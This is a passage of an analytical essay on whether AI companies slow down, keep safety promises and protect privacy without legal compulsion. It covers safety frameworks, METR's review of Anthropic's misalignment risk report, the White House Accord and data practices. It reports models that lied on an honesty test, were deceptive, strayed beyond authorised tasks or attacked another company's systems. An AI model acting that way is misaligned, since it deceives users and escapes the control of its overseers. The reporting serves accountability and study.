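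Amodei also said he had not favoured a slowdown in 2023 because models then were too weak to act on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could not have learned much from them about those dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His argument raises a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which safety advances at the same rate however slowly capabilities grow. If researchers need more capable models to find the next problems, slowing capabilities will eventually slow safety too, and a pause will achieve less than Fudenberg and Koh predict.

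### The replies and the obstacles

Within about a day, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. He promised to share more soon, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the idea.

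These replies don't show whether the companies would slow down together. If the companies are between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, each would slow down once it believed that the others would, so public agreement among their leaders could be very useful. If they are below the lower cutoff, each company would profit by breaking the agreement, however worried its leader was about everyone else. Leaders who care about more than profit might still keep their word, but they would have to resist pressure from investors and rivals to do it.

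*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) describes the obstacles. In theory the companies could slow down whenever they liked, but much of their progress comes from competing with one another, and they want profits. President Trump had pushed back against the idea, and his administration did not want America to lose its lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

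### What Anthropic has done since

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR published findings in November, including that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A rival can use a figure like that to judge how quickly a company is advancing, so it is more useful for coordinating a slowdown than a certificate that the company follows its own rules.

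On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law that would include speed limits, and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It had used some of the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

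Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the wait might get longer, and that even a short one keeps a new model from working on its successor immediately.

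The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI would reach much more dangerous capabilities six generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. The longer total is close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the time gained, because Anthropic's staff and older models can continue the research during each wait.

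Anthropic's actions are real but small. It accepted a delay of at least six weeks without waiting for rivals to match it, which a company that could think only of the race would not have done. Its shares had begun trading only weeks earlier. They rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so there was no clear sign that investors objected, although the rise may have had other causes.

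None of this limits how fast Anthropic's rivals can develop AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not mention the speed of development.

### Would it be legal?

Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals, because companies that agree not to compete can charge more and improve their products less. A promise among AI developers to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them.

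The European Union cannot grant an equivalent waiver. Constantin explains that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only informal protection it has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers environmental sustainability. An American waiver might therefore leave developers exposed to competition law in one of their largest markets.

Legal suspicion of such agreements is reasonable. Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so firms slow down together only to avoid a disaster. But training a frontier AI system is very expensive, so rivals could profit from agreeing to train fewer even if there were no danger. A regulator would struggle to tell that kind of agreement from one meant to prevent a disaster.

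Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Under existing US guidance, authorities weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning it automatically. But Gan's model doesn't include prices or customer demand, and Gan does not claim that it proves an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

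Developers can do a lot without an antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before working on safety. US cartel law mainly covers agreements between companies, so a company is generally free to delay its own model, admit evaluators and publish the results. In principle, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could pace themselves without speaking, because each only has to watch the other and respond. But companies that cannot talk would have to guess what pace their rivals think is safe, and might mistake an ordinary new model for a breach.

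### Competition with China

Even if every American developer agreed to slow down, Chinese developers might not. Anthropic says Chinese AI companies are "not far behind" in model intelligence, and that they have skilled researchers but too little computing power. It says they have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in US export controls on chips.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. In the pacing outcome, the firm that is behind always races, and the leader can keep to the safe pace while the follower catches up. The danger depends only on the leading model, so the follower's racing does no harm until then. If the leader expects the follower to start pacing too once it catches up, waiting can be worth losing the lead.

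A leader can lose little by waiting, even if the follower never slows down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader paces itself until such a rival catches up and then starts racing. It ends up with only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. If Chinese developers were six months of full-speed work behind and American developers slowed to half speed, the Americans would keep their lead for a year.

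But the model includes only profits, and governments may care about the lead for military reasons. It also applies the same safety threshold to everyone, whereas a developer with weak safeguards could cause a disaster with an AI system well behind the best. In June, Anthropic raised this worry about the least cautious actors.

Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Tighter controls would give American developers more time to go slowly without losing their lead, but they might also make China less willing to co-operate.

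Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

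Satellites could help count missile silos, but they cannot show how capable a model inside a data centre is. A government that suspected cheating might not find out until the other side released or used the model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this delay makes pacing harder. American developers can reduce the delay by letting METR into their offices, but the American and Chinese governments have no comparable arrangement. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two sides respond to an accident, but neither would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI.

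## What have AI companies done when only their own promises bound them?

Most of what AI companies have promised since 2023 is easier to do than slowing down, which is hard. They have promised, for example, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and publish the test results. Companies have done much of this without a law requiring it. But several have reinterpreted, weakened or dropped promises that might have delayed a release.

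### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

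Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well the companies had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question where they found enough evidence of a yes. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

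Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Customers rarely see this kind of security, and much of the harm from a theft could fall on strangers, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. The low score fits the idea that companies neglect residual safety. But it may partly reflect secrecy, since the companies never promised to publish their security practices and the details might help a thief. Some companies also develop few models of their own, so they had less to protect.

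The study cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did, because it gave them points for anything relevant they had done, even if they would have done it anyway. The wording of the commitments also gave companies a lot of leeway. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered only models more powerful than each signatory's own best model.

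The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored highest, each with at least 60 per cent. Journalists and governments watch these companies more closely than most of the others, so scrutiny may have raised their scores as much as the promises did. Wang and colleagues recommend making the next set of promises more precise, tailoring them to what each company does, and having companies report after six months on how they have kept them.

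### Companies that judge their own compliance

A safety framework should be easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it links particular capabilities to particular precautions, but the company that wrote it still decides what it means. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes uncovered by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

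The clearest case is xAI, which published its full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. In it, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time, just under the limit.

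In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. On a plain reading of OpenAI's own safety framework, that rating required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the framework and concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

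The same month, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that its existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done additional safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

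If that suspicion is right, the public used a new frontier model for seven days without a safety report. A week is a short delay, and Google may well have done the tests. OpenAI's case is more worrying, because the company made a precaution depend on an ability it could not reliably measure. A model might then have the ability for some time before OpenAI was sure enough to apply the precaution. In both cases, no outside body could settle the argument before the release.

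### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework stating that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Racing models predict this kind of response. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

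These conditions, especially the public announcement, are better than a quiet retreat. But the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as other companies become more reckless. If a rival's model already gives anyone who asks detailed help with a biological weapon, a second model that does the same adds little to the total danger, because attackers can use the first. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards, stay slightly more careful than the rival, and meet every condition. If each developer had a clause like this, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their standards.

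Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Critics also objected that the new framework no longer required tests of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most ambitious promise of any frontier developer. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy linked each level of dangerous capability to a set of precautions. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the precautions in place in time. Eleven other companies have since published similar frameworks.

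Anthropic's promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its precautions if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional.

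On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But protection against thieves with a government's resources is now mainly a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic says of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

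Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control, or if all its close rivals can make such an argument and it cannot. In both cases, a delay would set it back relatively little, because it either has time to spare or is catching up with a standard that its rivals already meet. Under the new policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when models of AI races predict that companies will cut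 safety most.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, gives a second reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, possibly for years, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. An independent tester would have felt much less of it, so this is a better argument against letting a company decide when its own penalty applies than against having a penalty.

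Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade others to stop. Anthropic introduced its filters against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a lot of research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such uncertain evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some rivals would see the pause as an opportunity.

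Many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had warned in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, also disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

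Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing precautions when it dropped the promise. It also began publishing Risk Reports, every three to six months, on the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It added a Roadmap of nonbinding safety goals that it expects to answer for in public.

Anthropic has already met one of these goals early. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal system that could get past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside volunteers, and it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that it finished in October. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the work appears real, and few customers would have asked for it. The goal did not require Anthropic to hold back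 a model, so meeting it is weak evidence that the company would keep a promise to do so.

Anthropic can still easily change its Responsible Scaling Policy. By July, it had published four more versions, each with its changes marked. Gallagher reports that when California began requiring developers to follow their own published frameworks, Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply. The policy's more detailed promises therefore stayed voluntary.

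### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

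| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

All three companies did best at sharing information, which doesn't have to delay a product, and worst at existential safety, which concerns dangers to humanity as a whole. According to the Future of Life Institute, the other six companies all got an F in existential safety.

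The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Williams and Freund worried in the spring that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. The index does not show that they did, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before the revision.

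The grades are the opinions of experts, who could each decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute itself campaigns against extreme risks from AI. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. An expert who thinks nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe will also give every company a low grade for existential safety, however hard it tries. The retreat from promises to pause is firmer evidence, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

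### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes withheld a model, or some of its capabilities, when no law required it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute showed that the danger was real. The institute says that Mythos Preview was the first model to defeat its small, weakly defended test network.

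Customer demand cannot easily explain Anthropic's decision to limit the release, since most customers could not use the model. Anthropic may have feared lawsuits or new rules if criminals had used it to attack strangers. But it limited the release before the government asked for similar limits on its later models, so conscience seems the best single explanation. The decision also cost less than cancelling the model would have, because Anthropic could still work with large organisations that might become bigger customers.

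Later limited releases are weaker evidence of what companies do when nobody compels them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the limits on GPT-5.6 and on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came from the US government.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. Here a company's own standard stopped a flagship release, which is good evidence that safety can come by default.

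Customers want an agent that tells the truth and does only what they authorise, so commercial motives could explain much of the decision. Fear of liability and regulation probably mattered too. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the attack and a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before it. If conscience alone had been enough, those earlier warnings should have had more effect. The delay was also short, about six weeks at most for customers, because OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

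Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released one much better at hacking.

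Moonshot published the weights in November, and it cannot recall them or watch how people use them. Removing dangerous knowledge during training was therefore one of the few precautions that might last. Customers gained little from this precaution, and those who test their own security may have preferred the higher score. That leaves conscience and fear of regulation as possible motives, and the public evidence does not distinguish between them. The AI Safety Index's experts thought that the grades of three other Chinese companies largely reflected China's regulatory environment, so regulation is plausibly part of the explanation for Moonshot too.

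In November Anthropic held back again. It postponed the training of its next model, and it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In February Karnofsky had doubted that a safety framework would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic has now slowed down a little without a promise requiring it, so a framework's wording may matter less than what a company's leaders want at the time.

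A company that warns about its own products may be sincere and may also hope to influence the rules that eventually bind it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report, Burke asked what the companies stood to gain from such warnings. Companies also choose which decisions to publicise, so the known cases of restraint may make them look more restrained than they are.

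### METR's review of Anthropic

A reviewer with access to a company's private evidence can check more than its promises. In October METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm in secret, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It also argues that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers, though it calls this only "somewhat likely" when the misalignment is hidden and pervasive.

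In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) said its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

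This safety is fragile because Anthropic and its rivals are working to remove the limits that provide it. The risk would rise if models became more capable while safeguards and alignment stayed the same, even if the models did not become malicious. Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in its argument, including that models might be better at acting covertly than it believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

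METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Wang and colleagues had warned that companies might be doing more than they disclose. METR's experience shows that companies can also be doing less than their disclosures suggest, so even a careful study of published documents may be too generous.

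The review still counts in favour of voluntary action. Anthropic let critics see unflattering evidence, and METR published a harsh judgement of Anthropic's work. Few companies in any industry invite such scrutiny. But METR had no power to make Anthropic improve its monitoring or withhold a model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies' pledge is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to set up internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside audits and to have a board committee at each company review that company's progress.

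*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the agreement is one page long and states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters the agreement was only a start.

Supporters and critics of the agreement mostly disagree about whether companies need anything stronger. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglected safety. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Ro Khanna, a Democratic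 congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the companies' leaders.

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way, because someone outside each company will at least look at its controls. But it repeats two of the faults that Wang and colleagues found, since its terms are vague and it makes the same demands of companies with different roles, including Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. The companies also choose the auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client.

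The Accord contains no penalty, but pressure from the White House may still make its promises more binding. A company that ignored the Accord would be defying a government that had already delayed or restricted several models that year. If companies comply for that reason, they will be responding more to the threat of enforcement than to conscience or customers.

On 3 December officials met the six companies and set the first deadlines for a "nonbinding accord", as Semafor called it in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an outside auditor. The companies face no penalty for missing that date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews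 fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies may therefore hire their auditors before anyone has settled the standards for the controls to be audited.

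## Do AI companies protect privacy when they are free not to?

The reader who disagreed with Dafoe thought privacy was a poor example of something that a race destroys, because consumers had already traded much of it for better or cheaper services. This is partly right, since even a company with no rivals would want personal data to improve its models and sell advertising. Its customers cannot see how it handles their data, and most keep its default settings. But people who give up their privacy under these conditions may still value it highly.

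### Why personal data is so cheap

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) argues that people may hand over their data for little or nothing even if they care about privacy. One person's data often reveals facts about other people, as when someone lets an app read friends' phone numbers from an address book. Once other people have given away most of what there is to know about you, you have little reason to protect the rest, and you will sell it for very little. Economists have often taken this willingness as evidence that people don't care much about privacy.

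They illustrate this with a platform and two users. In a version with round numbers, the platform values complete information about each user at $100. Ann values her privacy at $50, and Ben values his at $300. Ann and Ben are so alike that either one's data reveals 90 per cent of what the platform wants to know about the other.

If Ann sells her data, Ben loses $270 worth of privacy whatever he does. He has only $30 worth left to protect, so he will sell his own data for $30. Ben's data also reveals 90 per cent of the facts about Ann. That leaves her only $5 worth of privacy to protect, so she will accept $5 instead of the $50 she would have wanted if Ben had kept his data private.

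| | Gets | Gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $5 | Privacy worth $50 | Loses $45 |
| Ben | $30 | Privacy worth $300 | Loses $270 |
| Platform | Information worth $200 | $35 | Gains $165 |

Together, the three are $150 worse off than if nobody had sold anything. Ben's data gives the platform only $10 worth of new information, but the platform pays $30 for it because the purchase also lowers Ann's price by $45.

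Ann and Ben know what they are selling, and neither could do better by acting alone. Both would be better off if neither sold, but Ben can't stop Ann from selling. If he refused to sell, the platform could offer her $50 and still learn most of what it wanted to know about him.

Selling data is not always harmful in the model. If Ben valued his privacy at less than $100, the platform would gain more from the information than he and Ann lost. Sales do harm when people who care little about privacy reveal a lot about people who care more. Competition doesn't solve the problem, because a second platform would not change what Ann's data reveals about Ben. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition can make the problem worse. They suggest taxing data sales, or having an intermediary alter each person's data so that it reveals less about everyone else.

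The model shows how the problem arises but doesn't measure how large it is. Real users, however, know much less than Ann and Ben. Someone who asks a chatbot how to help a friend who drinks too much reveals the friend's secret to the developer, and the friend may never find out.

### What six developers chose

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University examined how six American developers use people's conversations with their chatbots. They read 28 privacy policies and related documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. By some estimates, the six companies had nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. All six appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default.

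| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside its chatbot. They also found that every company appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate misuse or check quality. The companies may do less than these documents allow.

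Developers have a strong reason to want their customers' chats, because they have already collected most of the English text on the public web and the chats are one of the few large sources left. Competition between developers makes this need more urgent, so it plays some part in the loss of privacy.

A customer who wanted the most private chatbot would have struggled to find it, and people can't reward a company for being more careful if they can't tell that it is. OpenAI spread its privacy rules over at least six documents. Only Microsoft said it tried to remove details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training on them. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information that could identify users.

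Anthropic was once an exception. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. It then began to train on them unless the user opted out, and to keep them for five years instead of 30 days. Users saw a large "Accept" button, with a smaller switch for training already turned on. Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's skills and help detect misuse. Anthropic later got the best grade in the AI Safety Index, so a developer can be relatively careful about catastrophes and still give up a privacy advantage over its rivals.

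The default setting matters because most people never change it. King and colleagues criticise the label on OpenAI's training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", as an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off. They recommend that lawmakers require developers to ask people's permission before training on their chats.

Developers already typically leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees to include it. A large company has lawyers who read the contract, and it can take a valuable account elsewhere if it dislikes the terms. Payment alone is not enough to get privacy by default. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying customers have it, but Anthropic's new terms also covered individuals who paid for Claude every month and lacked the power to negotiate.

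So some customers do get privacy by default, though the law probably helps even in their case. For example, a hospital may refuse to let a developer train on its records because it has a legal duty to keep them confidential.

People outside a company can also gain access to the chats it keeps. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order lasted until September and did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. In this case a legal requirement reduced privacy, and consumers again had less protection than businesses.

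### Conversations and advertising

Advertising gives a company another reason to study what people tell a chatbot. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Users could not opt out, although Meta said it would ignore conversations about topics like religion, health and politics. The change took effect in most countries on 16 December, but Meta left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which have strong privacy laws.

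OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised not to sell conversations to advertisers and said users could turn off personalised adverts. These promises still let OpenAI use a conversation about back pain, for example, to decide which advert to show, so an advertiser can reach the right person without reading the conversation.

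Anthropic promised that month to keep adverts out of Claude. It makes most of its money from businesses, so the promise cost it less than it would have cost Meta. Customers who dislike adverts can see them and switch to another chatbot, but they will find it much harder to notice whether a company has used a conversation to build a profile.

Google has not gone as far as Meta. According to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), the version of the policy that took effect on 16 October still generally rules out personalised adverts based on the contents of Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. But it adds an exception for people who choose to share that data with other Google services that support such adverts. They might do so by turning on Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Google's AI use their emails and photos to answer questions.

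People who don't connect Gmail are unaffected, which is better than having to find and reverse a default setting. But someone who connects it for help planning a holiday may not realise that this could also affect the adverts they see. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) adds that users can disconnect Gmail later, but data Google has already saved may remain in their search history. Anyone who connects Gmail also makes the choice for the people who wrote to them.

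### What a model can remember

A model can also leak personal data that nobody meant to reveal. Language models sometimes memorise a passage from their training data. Someone who types the beginning of the passage may then get the rest, including any name or address in it.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two sets of training data that differ in one example, and *M* is a training method that includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

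Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ.

When ε is small, training gives almost the same results with or without the example, so the finished model reveals very little about it. The δ is a tiny allowance for cases where this limit fails.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained this way from the start, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Ignoring δ, studying the model can multiply an investigator's odds that a particular passage was in its training data by at most exp(2), or about 7.4. An investigator who began 1 per cent sure could end up about 7 per cent sure, and one who began 50 per cent sure could reach 88 per cent.

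In ordinary training, each passage of text changes the model's weights. When Google trained VaultGemma, it limited how much any one passage could change the weights, then added random noise to the combined change from each batch of about 518,000 passages. The model could still learn patterns that appeared in thousands of passages, but the noise hid details that appeared in only one.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether VaultGemma had memorised any of its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. They detected some in every ordinary version of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, but less in the newer ones. Ordinary improvements in training have therefore reduced memorisation without differential privacy, which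 gives some support to the view that privacy comes by default. But a low average rate does not guarantee that a particular person's address in the data will stay private.

VaultGemma's guarantee has a price. The table gives its scores in per cent, next to those of two ordinary models.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
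| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

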